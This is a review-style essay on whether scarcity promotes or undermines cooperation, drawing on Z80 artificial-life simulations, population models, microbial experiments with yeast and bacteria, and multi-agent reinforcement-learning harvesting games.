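In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with about 131,000 programs of 64 random bytes each, whereas Tierra's ancestor could already copy itself. They repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them, ran the combined code, which could overwrite itself, and split it in two again. Self-replicators took hold within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They got similar results with machine code for the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) reports that, in a later Z80 world, penalizing running time led to programs that used less energy by running some of their code only under certain conditions.

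*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) adds a social dilemma to a Z80 world. The simulation starts with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy, can store up to 255, and meets one other program. The two share a loop of memory in which each can overwrite the other. Each instruction uses one unit of energy, and a program with energy E₁ runs the next instruction with probability E₁/(E₁ + E₂), so the program with more energy tends to act more often. There is no command for reproduction, so a program has to copy its own code over its partner's. A hand-written program of 11 bytes can do this.

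The researchers also supplied an instruction called STEAL. It removes δ units from the partner and gives a fraction α of them, normally 80%, to the program that runs it. The rest vanishes. If copying costs 11 units and a program steals 16 units at most once, its energy changes in a round as follows:

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

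A program always gains 12.8 units of energy by stealing, but each theft lowers the pair's combined gain by 3.2 units. Two programs gain 26 units together if they leave each other's energy alone, and 19.6 if both steal. If energy translated directly into offspring, programs that steal would take over.

Stealing settled at a low level when programs met random partners and had no memory of past meetings. This held for every theft size tested, and also when programs could set the amount themselves. Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it doesn't run STEAL while copying itself. This is a low bar. Cooperative programs avoid wasting energy, but like every program in this world, they reproduce by destroying their partner's code.

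### Why theft stayed rare

One explanation is that thieves run out of energy before they finish copying. Suppose that two programs have only their new rations, ε units each, and that a thief steals at each of the L steps it needs to copy itself. Each step then uses up one unit and destroys another (1 − α)δ. The thief fails if

2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ).

With 11 steps, 80% efficiency and a ration of 24, thefts above about 16.8 units per step are ruinous. The limit would be about 5.9 with a ration of 12 and about 53 with a ration of 64. In this simplified model, scarcity limits selfishness because a pair with a smaller ration can tolerate less waste.

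An experiment by Jha and colleagues fits the formula. They switched off mutation and seeded random code with 1% working replicators and, separately, 1% STEAL instructions. Defectors stayed below 20% of the population and did significantly worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16.

A broader set of runs fits the formula less well. The researchers shortened STEAL from two bytes to one, which made mutation more likely to create it and less likely to break it. They then tried six theft sizes at four levels of efficiency. Averaged over efficiency, defectors made up 11% of the population when each theft took 4 units, 31% at 16, 8% at 24 and 30% at 64. Efficiency hardly affected their average share, which was 21.0% when they kept a quarter of what they took and 20.4% when they kept 95%. With the same ration and an 11-step copier, the formula predicts that the least efficient defectors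 would starve at five of the six theft sizes and the most efficient at none. Starvation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that defectors stayed in the minority. The formula also leaves out savings, which can reach 510 units for a pair of programs.

Jha and colleagues consider the timing of reproduction more important. To isolate its effect, they built a simpler model of 1,000 agents, each of which always cooperates or always defects. Two cooperators gain 2 units each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. In each pair, one agent's strategy replaces the other's, and the strategy of the agent with more energy is more likely to survive.

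Suppose a cooperator and a defector meet with 10 units of energy each. If their energy after playing sets the odds of winning, the defector has 13.5 units to the cooperator's 8 and wins 63% of the time. Defectors took over under this rule, even though they drained each other's energy. If their energy before playing sets the odds, each has an even chance, and a cooperator that wins takes the defector's place and the energy the defector just gained. Cooperators took over under this second rule.

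Cooperators also won when agents copied themselves before playing. Although pairs formed at random, copying left each pair with two cooperators or two defectors, so every cooperator played with its own copy. When the timing of copying could also evolve, cooperators took over unless two defectors gained energy from each other, and even then cooperators kept a substantial share of the population.

An execution log from the Z80 world shows how a thief can gain from stealing and still be overwritten. The thief started with 157 units and its partner with 200. It stole twice, taking 32 units and keeping 24, which left it with more than its partner. But the partner had started overwriting the thief's code between the thefts, and it eventually replaced all 32 bytes. The partner's new copy inherited the thief's remaining 177 units. This is only one encounter, so it doesn't show how often overwriting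 decides the outcome.

### When theft paid, and when energy collapsed

Stealing did spread widely in one variant, where programs met only their neighbours on a grid. Jha and colleagues stopped giving free energy to programs that held more than 128 units, added an instruction for sharing energy without loss, and always let the program with more energy run first. When each theft took 16 units and programs used their own energy to run instructions, stealing became common. When the energy came instead from the program whose memory an instruction used, sharing became common.

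The cut-off probably changed how theft affected the group. A program above 128 units gets no energy from outside, but if a neighbour takes some of its energy, it may qualify for free energy again. A theft can then bring more energy into the pair than it destroys. Jha and colleagues found that stealing and sharing persisted where they raised the population's total energy, so here selfish behaviour did not reduce collective welfare as it usually does.

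Total energy could also fall for reasons other than theft. When some places on the grid supplied much more energy than others, populations in which programs met random partners ended up with little energy and simple code. Populations in which programs met only their neighbours kept far more energy, because efficient replicators could evolve in rich areas and spread into poorer ones.

In another experiment, programs could earn energy by solving sums. Two programs received 6ε each if both solved a joint sum, and 5ε each if they solved separate sums. If one solved the joint sum and the other solved its own, the first received 2ε and the second 7ε. Free energy was available only to programs whose reserves fell below a threshold. When the threshold was 25% of capacity, the programs came to favour the joint sum. Stealing rose while they were evolving the necessary code, then declined as total energy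 climbed. With higher thresholds, which made free energy easier to get, programs solved fewer sums.

None of this directly tests whether a smaller ration reduces theft. Jha and colleagues tried rations from 12 to 64 in preliminary runs and chose 24 for the experiments. When the ration was too low, programs starved before they could copy themselves, and when it was high, they had no need for social behaviour. The claim that scarcity limits theft is therefore based more on the formula than on the main runs.

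### Sharing food when its location is unpredictable

In *Emergence of Collective Behavior in Evolving Populations of Flying Agents*, Spector, Klein and colleagues (2005) gave self-reproducing programs the opposite option, an instruction for feeding a neighbour. The programs controlled agents that flew through a simulated three-dimensional world looking for food, which regrew after they ate it. The instruction transferred 0.01 units of energy, out of a maximum of 1, to a nearby agent that had less.

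Spector and colleagues expected sharing to evolve when food was unpredictable, because it would act as insurance against bad luck. They varied how often food sources drifted to new places, from an average of once every 20 time steps to once every 2,000. In 1,625 runs, of which 936 lasted long enough to analyse, they compared four versions of the instruction:

- Charity: the neighbour receives the energy.
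- Mutual: the neighbour receives it only if it has itself tried to share at least once.
- Waste: the giver loses the energy and nobody receives it.
- No effect: nobody gains or loses anything.

Sharing was most common where food moved most often, but it was also common where food was most stable, so the researchers consider their hypothesis only partly confirmed. The comparison with the no-effect version weakens the hypothesis further. Where food moved most often, agents used the charity version significantly less than the no-effect version, which suggests that selection acted against unconditional giving there. Mutual sharing did about as well as the no-effect version, and better than charity in the two least stable settings.

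The waste version is better evidence that the benefits of sharing mattered. A giver loses as much energy in waste as in charity, yet charity was significantly more common at three of the four stability levels. The donated energy probably often went to agents that carried the same instruction, since offspring were born near their mothers and agents could direct food to neighbours of a similar colour.

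## When scarcity protects cooperators: a resource model and experiments with yeast

*Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) describes a population in which defectors take over when resources are abundant, and cooperators survive only if the supply falls below a threshold. This is the opposite of what we would expect if shortages make selfishness more tempting. The cooperators have no memory, recognise nobody and never change their behaviour. They also meet defectors at random, so none of the protections on Nowak's list helps them.

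### A population that lives on gifts and theft

Each individual in the model holds either one unit of resources or none. Every individual receives an average of γ units from the environment per unit of time, whatever its strategy. An individual that has a unit and receives another splits into two copies with one unit each. For every birth, a randomly chosen individual dies, so the population size stays constant.

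Cooperators do nothing else, so cooperation only means not stealing, as it did among the Z80 programs. A defector can attack only while it holds a unit. It attacks random individuals at rate α and takes what they have. In each attack, it loses its own unit with probability q, even if the victim had nothing to steal.

The outcome depends on q and on the ratio β = α/γ, which is high when defectors attack often or when resources are scarce. Let a round be the time in which each individual receives one unit on average. If c₁ and c₀ are the shares of the population that are cooperators with and without a unit, and d₁ and d₀ are the same for defectors, then

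dc₀/dt = βc₁d₁ − c₀ − fc₀

dc₁/dt = −βc₁d₁ + c₀ + c₁ − fc₁

dd₁/dt = −βqd₁ + βc₁d₁ + d₀ + d₁ − fd₁.

The term βc₁d₁ counts thefts from cooperators, which move them from c₁ to c₀ and enrich defectors. Defectors spend βqd₁ on their attacks. The remaining terms cover gifts from the environment, births and deaths. Since deaths match births, the death rate is

f = (c₁ + d₁)(1 + β(1 − q)d₁).

### Either side of the threshold

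If an attacker loses its unit in half of its attacks (q = 0.5), the threshold is β = 7.58. Below it, cooperators die out from any starting point, and above it they settle at a share of about 0.53(1 − 7.58/β).

Now suppose defectors attack at a rate of 20. Then β is 4 if each individual receives 5 units per unit of time, and 20 if it receives 1 unit. The table shows what happens when a few cooperators appear among defectors.

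| | Abundant resources (β = 4) | Scarce resources (β = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the supply that defectors spend on attacks | 75% | 98% |
| Births per defector per round | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Births per cooperator per round | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Cooperators in the long run | 0% | 33% |

Requejo and Camacho explain the transition by the number of defectors that can attack, since few hold the unit they need for an attack when resources are scarce. In a population of defectors, the share that can attack falls from 38% at β = 4 to 10% at β = 20. But the resource supply falls even faster, so a cooperator suffers more attacks for every unit it receives, almost 2 when resources are scarce compared with 1.5 when they are abundant. This lowers its birth rate from 0.50 to 0.42. Scarcity hurts defectors far more, because attacking uses up nearly everything they get.

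The threshold therefore depends strongly on how many resources an attack uses. It is close to 1/q³, which gives 8 for q = 0.5, 64 for q = 0.25 and 1,000 for q = 0.1. If an attack used no resources, no shortage would be severe enough to save the cooperators.

Cooperators never take over completely either. A lone defector among them finds a unit to steal in every attack, so it can always invade. At β = 20, the mixed population has 0.45 births per individual per round, compared with 1 for cooperators alone and 0.19 for defectors alone.

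### Why the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma

Let R be the average amount that a defector gets from attacking a cooperator. The payoffs from a meeting are

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator gets | 0 | −R |
| Defector gets | R − q | −q |

When resources are so abundant that cooperators always hold a unit, R is 1. With q = 0.5, the game is then a prisoner's dilemma, because a defector gets 0.5 more than a cooperator against either kind of partner, but two defectors get −0.5 each while two cooperators get 0. If cooperators hold a unit only half the time, R is 0.5 and the two rows of the table are identical, so an individual does equally well with either strategy.

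The population moves towards this neutral point by itself. If defectors become too common, little is left to steal from cooperators, so R drops and the cooperators recover. In the mixed population with q = 0.5, R settles at 0.45, slightly less than the resources an attack uses. Cooperators hold more resources on average and so lose more when they die, and the gap makes up for this difference.

This feedback already appeared in Requejo and Camacho's *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations* (2011). In their model, individuals could store any amount of resources and split in two at 1,000 units. A defector spent a fixed amount of resources to steal up to a fixed maximum. For defectors that spend 300 units to steal at most 600, the researchers roughly estimate that the average theft brings in 420 units times the share of cooperators, so defectors gain more than they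 spend only if cooperators make up more than 71% of the population. Defectors spread above that share and decline below it.

In the 2011 model, however, making resources scarcer did not help cooperators. Individuals died at a constant rate, so halving the supply halved the population and left each survivor with as much as before. The 2013 result depends on the assumption that something other than the supply, such as space, fixes the number of individuals, so a smaller supply leaves less for each. Requejo and Camacho suggest testing this in a chemostat, a vessel in which fresh nutrients continuously replace used ones.

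Both models include defectors from the start and have no mutation, so they describe how selfishness spreads but not how it emerges. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Evolutionary Social Interaction Networks*, Herdeanu (2021) simulated agents with limited resources and no predefined strategies, and found that defection evolved as a response to cooperation.

### Colonies on a shared resource

Requejo and Camacho's individuals mix freely, so a defector that has robbed its neighbours can move on to fresh victims. Ali, in *Cooperative behavior in a spatial model of "commons"*, studied agents that have to live with the damage they do. Each occupies one square of a grid and shares a resource with the eight agents around it. It has a cooperative level s between 0 and 1 and harvests at a rate of 2 − s, so a fully selfish agent harvests twice as fast as a fully cooperative one. Its income is

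(2 − s) × (average level of the nine agents in its neighbourhood).

If all nine have a level of 1, each earns 1, the most that all nine can earn at the same time. If all have a level of 0, they destroy the resource and earn nothing. At each step, the highest earner in a square's neighbourhood takes over that square. A small fraction of agents also change to a random level.

In a colony of agents at level 8/13 (about 0.62), each agent earns 0.85. A lone agent at level 0.2 earns 1.02 among them, so copies of it replace its neighbours. But when it is surrounded by others at its own level, it earns only 0.36. Selfish agents therefore lose their advantage as soon as they form a block, and in Ali's simulations they survived only as thin lines between compact colonies of cooperators. About 71% of the population had levels between 8/13 and 5/7, and about 25% had levels between roughly 0.1 and 0.3.

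Full altruists died out, mainly because slightly less cooperative agents outcompeted them. Where a colony at cooperation level 1 meets a colony at level 0.7 along a straight border, the strongest altruists earn 1, but the level 0.7 agents on the border earn 1.04, so they advance. When mutations were rare, colonies with cooperation levels above 8/13 could persist if defectors occupied the weak corners of their borders and kept out moderate cooperators.

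Ali didn't vary how fast the resource regrew, so we can't use the model to determine whether a shortage helps cooperators. It does show that cooperators can persist when overuse hurts only those nearby. The rule for taking over squares also has a large effect, because a square always goes to the top earner, even when its lead is small.

### Yeast that feed their neighbours

Baker's yeast grows best on simple sugars such as glucose. When it has only sucrose, it can make an enzyme, invertase, that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose just outside the cell membrane. The cell that made the enzyme captures only about 1% of these sugars, and the rest drift away to other cells. Making invertase takes energy and materials, so a cell that makes none and lives on its neighbours' sugar can grow faster than they do.

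Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, mixed normal yeast, which produces invertase, with cells that lacked the gene for it. Each day they transferred 1/667 of each culture to fresh medium, so a culture had to double more than nine times a day just to maintain its size. For five days, or about 50 generations, they followed 60 cultures that started with different densities and shares of producers.

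In cultures that started with enough producers, the shares of the two kinds swung back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts until producers settled at 8.6% of the population. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (Allen and Nowak, 2013) describes the feedback behind these swings. Where producers are plentiful, there is sugar for everyone, and non-producers multiply faster because making the enzyme slows growth. As producers become rarer, sugar runs short and the whole population shrinks. In a sparse population, the 1% of the sugar that producers keep for themselves gives them an advantage. Their share then rises, sugar becomes more plentiful, and non-producers spread again.

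Non-producers grew to more than 90% of the population but had little effect on its size. The mixed cultures had about 57,800 cells per microlitre, only 3% fewer than the 59,600 in cultures of producers alone, because a few producers made nearly enough sugar for the whole population.

The harm appeared when conditions suddenly worsened. On one day, Sanchez and Gore transferred only 1/32,000 of each culture instead of 1/667. All six pure producer cultures survived, and all six mixed cultures died out. The mixed cultures had only a twelfth as many producers, a difference that had not shown up in the cell counts. After the shock, a microlitre contained about 1.9 producers in the pure cultures but 0.16 in the mixed ones, too few to supply enough sugar. By the researchers' measurements, mixed populations could withstand a shock only about a fifth as strong as pure ones could.

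The speed of the change mattered too. When Sanchez and Gore switched permanently from transferring 1/667 of each culture to transferring 1/1,739, only one of six mixed cultures survived, but all six survived when they first transferred 1/1,333 for ten days. The cultures containing only producers survived both treatments.

Cultures that started with too few producers collapsed. Scarcity favoured these cooperators, so their share of the population rose, but the population died before there were enough of them to feed it. A rising share of cooperators therefore does not always mean that a group is recovering.

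### Is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, object to calling invertase production cooperation. The replicator equation assumes that differences in growth come only from the game. In a medium with only sucrose, a rare producer grows faster than a rare non-producer because it keeps some of the sugar it makes. They argue that coexistence seemed puzzling only because biologists had applied an equation that doesn't fit.

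They use a standard ecological model instead, in which a population n₁ of cooperators and a population n₂ of defectors grow according to

dn₁/dt = n₁(r₁ − 3n₁ − 5n₂)

dn₂/dt = n₂(r₂ + n₁ − 4n₂).

The coefficients −3, −5, 1 and −4 rank in the same order as the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. If the growth rates r₁ and r₂ are equal, the cooperators die out. If r₁ is more than 25% higher than r₂, both kinds survive. With r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 1, cooperators make up 37.5% of the population.

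Producers survive partly because they get something back, which is a good reason not to treat yeast as evidence that unconditional altruism can survive on its own. Whatever we call the non-producers, Sanchez and Gore still found that they made the population more fragile.

Producers can also evolve a better defence. In *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve*, Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024) used stronger non-producers, which could digest some sucrose inside the cell and beat producers in one-day contests at every starting share. But over about 100 generations, producers fell only from about 10% to 6% of the population and then held steady. The evolved producers that the team tested made more invertase than their ancestors, not less as we might expect. The extra sugar made competitors use their food less efficiently and made the producers take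 up sugar faster.

### When cheats helped the group

In most of the cases so far, a group does best when everyone cooperates. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found an exception in yeast. They spread producers and non-producers in different proportions on plates with 2% sucrose and counted the cells once the sugar had run out. Mixed populations reached higher cell counts than populations of producers alone.

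Making invertase did put the producers at a disadvantage. When MacLean and colleagues grew both kinds on a limited supply of glucose, where the enzyme was useless, non-producers had a 4% advantage. Invertase was also useful to the group, since producers alone grew about 20% faster on sucrose than non-producers alone. But too many producers led to waste. They released sugar in a short, intense burst, and yeast grows less per sugar molecule when sugar is abundant. They also kept making invertase after the sucrose was gone. With some non-producers present, the burst was less intense and lasted longer.

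According to the researchers' model, the mixture does best only under three conditions:

- Cells use sugar less efficiently when they have more of it.
- Producers make costly enzyme even when there is no sucrose left to split.
- The population is not perfectly mixed, so some cells get more of the burst than others.

If any one of these is missing, producers do best alone. MacLean and colleagues confirmed two of the predictions. The advantage of the mixture disappeared in well-shaken flasks, and also at 0.01% sucrose, where sugar is so scarce that cells use it efficiently anyway. Non-producers thus helped the group by limiting waste when food was fairly plentiful, but not when it was very scarce. Selection favoured non-producers until producers made up an estimated 38% to 46% of the mixture. In the model, this mixture yields more cells than producers alone, but fewer than the best mixture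 would.

Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, describe how cheats can also help by causing a disaster. They engineered *E. coli* to release a signalling molecule that switches on tolerance to an antibiotic. A second strain responded to the molecule but did not make it. The researchers divided the bacteria among many small wells, let them grow, added the antibiotic and pooled the survivors.

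When only 20% of the cells were producers, they made too little of the molecule and most of the bacteria died. The more bacteria died, the fewer cells were left to start each well in the next round. Small founding groups are more likely to consist of a single kind. If a fifth of the cells are producers, a group with one founder has a 20% chance of containing only producers, while a group with ten founders has about a one in ten million chance. Groups of producers survived the second dose of antibiotic more often than other groups, so when Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues pooled the wells, both the producers' share and the total population had risen.

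The same process repeats in their computer model. Cheats spread, the population collapses, groups of cooperators rebuild it, and new cheats appear. But the recovery depends on the division into groups, which the researchers imposed by pipetting the bacteria into separate wells. In a single flask, the surviving cheats would have shared whatever the producers made. The recovery also involved killing most of the population, and a slightly harsher shock might have left no producers to rebuild it.

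### When shortages make cooperation more expensive

Other experiments with microbes support the usual expectation that abundant resources encourage cooperation. Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, varied the nutrients available to two species. One species makes a glue that takes resources to produce but lets the cells form a mat at the surface of the liquid, where there is more oxygen. After 16 days, glue-making cells made up a larger share of the population where nutrients were more abundant. The other species releases molecules called siderophores, which capture iron. With more nutrients, siderophore producers were at less of a disadvantage against non-producers, though they never did better than them.

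Brockhurst and colleagues think this happens because well-fed cells benefit less from extra growth, so they give up less by spending resources on the group. They kept iron scarce throughout and varied the nutrients cells use to make siderophores. They would not expect the same result from adding iron, because cells with plenty of iron don't need siderophores.

Sexton and Schuster (2017), in *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, tested whether the advantage of not producing pyoverdine, a siderophore made mostly of carbon and nitrogen, depends on which nutrient is scarce. In a chemostat where carbon was the limiting nutrient, non-producers grew at a rate of 0.210 per hour and producers at 0.181. This difference doubles the ratio of non-producers to producers about once a day, and non-producers eventually reached about 95% of the population.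 When phosphorus was the limiting nutrient, non-producers had no advantage, even though producers made similar amounts of pyoverdine. Cells that run out of phosphorus have carbon to spare, so making pyoverdine does not slow their growth.

Sexton and Schuster's result reconciles much of the evidence. A shortage of the material that cooperation uses up makes cooperating a greater sacrifice and helps cheats. A shortage of something else may leave that sacrifice unchanged. In Requejo and Camacho's model, only defectors have to use the scarce resource to act, so a shortage hurts selfish behaviour most.

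The timing of scarcity can also matter. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that cheats in the social bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* often did worse if the bacteria had lived on few nutrients before they starved and began to cooperate. In some cases, this history prevented cheating altogether.

A sparse population can also deprive cheats of partners, even when the food supply stays the same. Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, grew yeast that forms heavy clusters alongside single cells, which grow faster but sink only by clinging to a cluster. Each day the researchers kept only the yeast that had sunk. When they diluted the cultures before this step, single cells met fewer clusters and disappeared faster.

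### What was different for the silent robots

The Lausanne foraging robots stopped revealing where food was by keeping their lamps off, which took no resources. In Requejo and Camacho's terms, q was zero for this selfish behavior, so no shortage could have left the robots with too few resources to do it.

The robots also didn't live off each other's stocks, so one that had already found the food could keep eating however poorly the others did. By contrast, a defector that robs everyone around it, or a yeast cell surrounded by other non-producers, soon has nothing left to exploit. Shimoji and Sakama's free riders and liars are closer to the yeast because they relied on honest searchers.

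Unrelated robots also got nothing back for lighting up at the food, whereas a yeast producer keeps a little of the sugar it releases.

Finally, the Lausanne researchers bred a full population of robots for every generation, however poorly the previous one had fed, so misleading signals could never shrink the population. This ruled out two effects that helped producers in the microbe experiments. In the yeast cultures, sugar shortages that followed the spread of non-producers gave producers the advantage again, and in the *E. coli* wells, mass deaths left small groups in which producers could recover.

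## Reinforcement learners harvesting shared apples

A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more reward. If an agent is rewarded only for the apples it eats itself, it can learn within its own lifetime to take apples at others' expense, without reproduction or imitation.

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind published two experiments in 2017 that set the pattern for later work. In both, each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. Learning moves this estimate towards

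r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ it could take next. The discount factor γ, normally 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. An apple 100 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of an apple now, so waiting for fruit to grow back costs an agent something even if no rival will take it.

### Fighting over scarce apples

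In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a game called Gathering. An eaten apple came back after a fixed number of frames, N_apple, so a longer delay meant scarcer food. Agents could also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice left the game for N_tagged frames. Firing earned no reward and took time the agent could have spent eating.

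The researchers varied how quickly apples came back and how long time-outs lasted, trained each pair of agents for 40 million steps, and counted how often agents fired while both agents were in play. Agents fired more when apples came back slowly and when time-outs were long, since a long time-out gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. When apples came back faster than one agent could collect them, agents did not learn to fight, because removing a rival would have gained them nothing.

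Leibo and colleagues controlled the apple supply, so their results are good evidence that the shortage caused the aggression. In Requejo and Camacho's model, scarcity had the opposite effect because defectors ran out of the resource they needed to attack. Firing a beam in Gathering uses no apples, so agents with few apples could fire as often as agents with many.

Aggression also depended on what the agents were able to learn. Agents with larger neural networks fired more, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. In a second game, where two wolves earned more by hunting together, teamwork was the harder skill, and larger networks made agents more cooperative. An agent in Gathering may therefore be peaceful because it has not yet learned to fight. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive, since the benefit of knocking out a rival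 comes later.

### An orchard that regrows from what is left

In Gathering, apples regrew on schedule no matter how many the agents ate. But Perolat and colleagues designed their commons game so that overharvesting destroys the supply. At each step, the probability that an apple regrows at an empty site depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
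|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

If an agent picks one of the last three apples in a patch, apples regrow at the empty sites nearby only a fifth as fast. If it picks the last one, the patch stays bare until the orchard resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

Suppose that picking an apple now prevents three from growing later. An agent alone in the orchard would give up three later apples for one now. If twelve agents share the orchard and each is equally likely to get the later apples, the picker gives up only a quarter of a later apple on average.

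For about the first 900 episodes of training, the orchard stayed healthy and the group's harvest was close to its eventual peak. The agents left apples behind mainly because they were still bad at finding them, rather than out of restraint. Between about episodes 900 and 1,500, they became so efficient that they could strip the orchard within 500 steps. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random. The harvest then recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level.

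The recovery came from excluding rivals. Each agent had a beam that could remove another for 25 steps. Agents had stopped using it early in training, when it didn't benefit them, but once apples were very scarce they learned to remove rivals and take the apples themselves. As training continued, they did this even when apples were more plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at once, the stock lasted for the whole episode. When the researchers disabled the beam, groups often ran out of apples early. *Gossip Agents* (2026) also concludes that exclusion, rather than voluntary restraint, sustains the apple stock in this game.

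Overharvesting thus created a scarcity that made the agents aggressive, as in Gathering, but here the aggression relieved the scarcity. The agents also became more aggressive than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent always earned more by using the beam, no matter how many others used it, but the total harvest was highest when seven agents did not use it.

In another version, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It guarded a small territory, harvested there sustainably, and earned more than the other eleven, which stripped the rest of the map of apples. When all agents had beams and the map had walls that made territories easy to defend, harvests became more unequal between agents. On a map with one especially productive region, the agent that did best early in training stayed ahead throughout.

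### Foragers in a world that never resets

In the commons game, agents got a fresh orchard each episode, however badly they had treated the last one. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) removed these resets in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*. They released 330 agents into a grid of 80,000 squares and let the population evolve for a million steps. Food grew mainly next to other food, and faster towards one edge of the map.

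A small neural network with a memory controlled each agent. The network's connections changed only by mutation when an agent reproduced, so selection shaped the agents' behavior, as reward does in the other experiments. There was no score. Each item of food gave an agent enough energy for 40 steps, and it could store enough for 120. An agent had a child after keeping its energy above a threshold for 140 steps, and it died after 200 steps without energy or at the age of 650.

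Food was plentiful at first, and most agents kept moving. From about step 200,000, as food became scarcer, more agents stayed in one place and waited for it to spread. The moving and waiting agents then coexisted.

Hamon and colleagues placed 50 evolved agents, one at a time, in small test worlds with different amounts of food to see whether individuals adjusted to their surroundings. Nine held back when food was abundant and ate more readily when it was scarce, even though scarcity had favoured patient foragers over the generations. They may have done so because sparse food spreads too slowly to be worth waiting for. The other agents behaved much the same in every world.

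The researchers then let agents reproduce in a test world with plenty of food. New agents appeared after 20 steps. In a comparison across 50 agents and ten trials, the average agent ate significantly more than in the same world without reproduction. The researchers attribute this rise in what they call foraging efficiency to patient foragers becoming greedier under pressure from competitors. After the initial rush, the group slowed down, spread out, and stayed near resources without eating them. This slowdown is less certain than the rise because it is an observation that the researchers illustrate with a video.

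Kinship may explain the slowdown, because children are born on their parent's square and are likely to eat the food it leaves uneaten, but Hamon and colleagues did not test this. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) used another world without resets and found that agents evolved to feed their own offspring.

Three of Hamon and colleagues' five runs collapsed, and these results come from one of the two that survived. Without resets, a population that eats everything dies out, so the runs that last long enough to study are more likely to include agents that show some restraint.

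### What later studies changed

The recovery that Perolat and colleagues found depends on the learning algorithm. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced both the collapse and the recovery with deep Q-networks. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), now a more common method, also collapsed but never recovered, even with prolonged training and different settings. One possible reason is that PPO learns only from recent behaviour, and once all the agents are greedy, they stop encountering episodes in which the apples last. A deep Q-network also learns from stored older experience. The researchers did not test this explanation. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the harvest of self-interested learners also rose to a peak, then fell and settled well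 below it.

The strongest evidence that the reward makes these agents greedy comes from Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*. They trained PPO agents in three orchards and varied how much each agent benefited from the apples that others ate. An agent kept a share s of its own reward r_i and divided the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, so its reward after the exchange was

s r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards).

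The table gives the average harvest. In the first column, 0 means agents kept everything they earned, and 1 means another agent's apple was worth as much to them as their own.

| Value of another's apple | Open orchard | Two rooms, one entrance each | Two rooms, two entrances each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
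| 1 | 420 | 338 | 342 |

In the open orchard, agents with fully shared rewards collected more than six times as much as agents with individual rewards. They also left about 24 apples on the map, while the agents with individual rewards left fewer than one. The algorithm and the orchard were the same, so the difference must come from the rewards.

A little sharing helped much more in the orchards with rooms than in the open orchard. With sharing at 0.25, the harvest nearly tripled in the rooms with one entrance but barely changed in the open orchard, where a single greedy agent can reach every patch and take the last apple. In the orchard with rooms, a greedy agent that has emptied one room has to find its way into the next.

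The number of apples left measures restraint, but more restraint isn't always better. Agents that Guo, Shi and colleagues trained with a strongly altruistic goal left about 38 apples in the open orchard but collected only 255, because they sometimes passed up fruit so that others could have it. Montanier and Bredeche's robots similarly gave up more food than was good for the group.

### Greed or failure to learn restraint

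When agents empty an orchard, they may have learned to be greedy because each would earn less by holding back, given what the others do. Or each might earn more by holding back but not have learned this.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear failure to learn in a mushroom game for five agents. A red mushroom gave one point to the agent that ate it. A green one gave two points divided among all five, so the eater got only 0.4. But eating a mushroom made more of the same colour grow, and everyone gained when others later ate the extra green ones. Each agent would have been better off eating green mushrooms, yet PPO agents that trained as a full group ate almost only red. Making agents share their rewards did not help, but they learned to eat green when the researchers started with one agent and added the others gradually.

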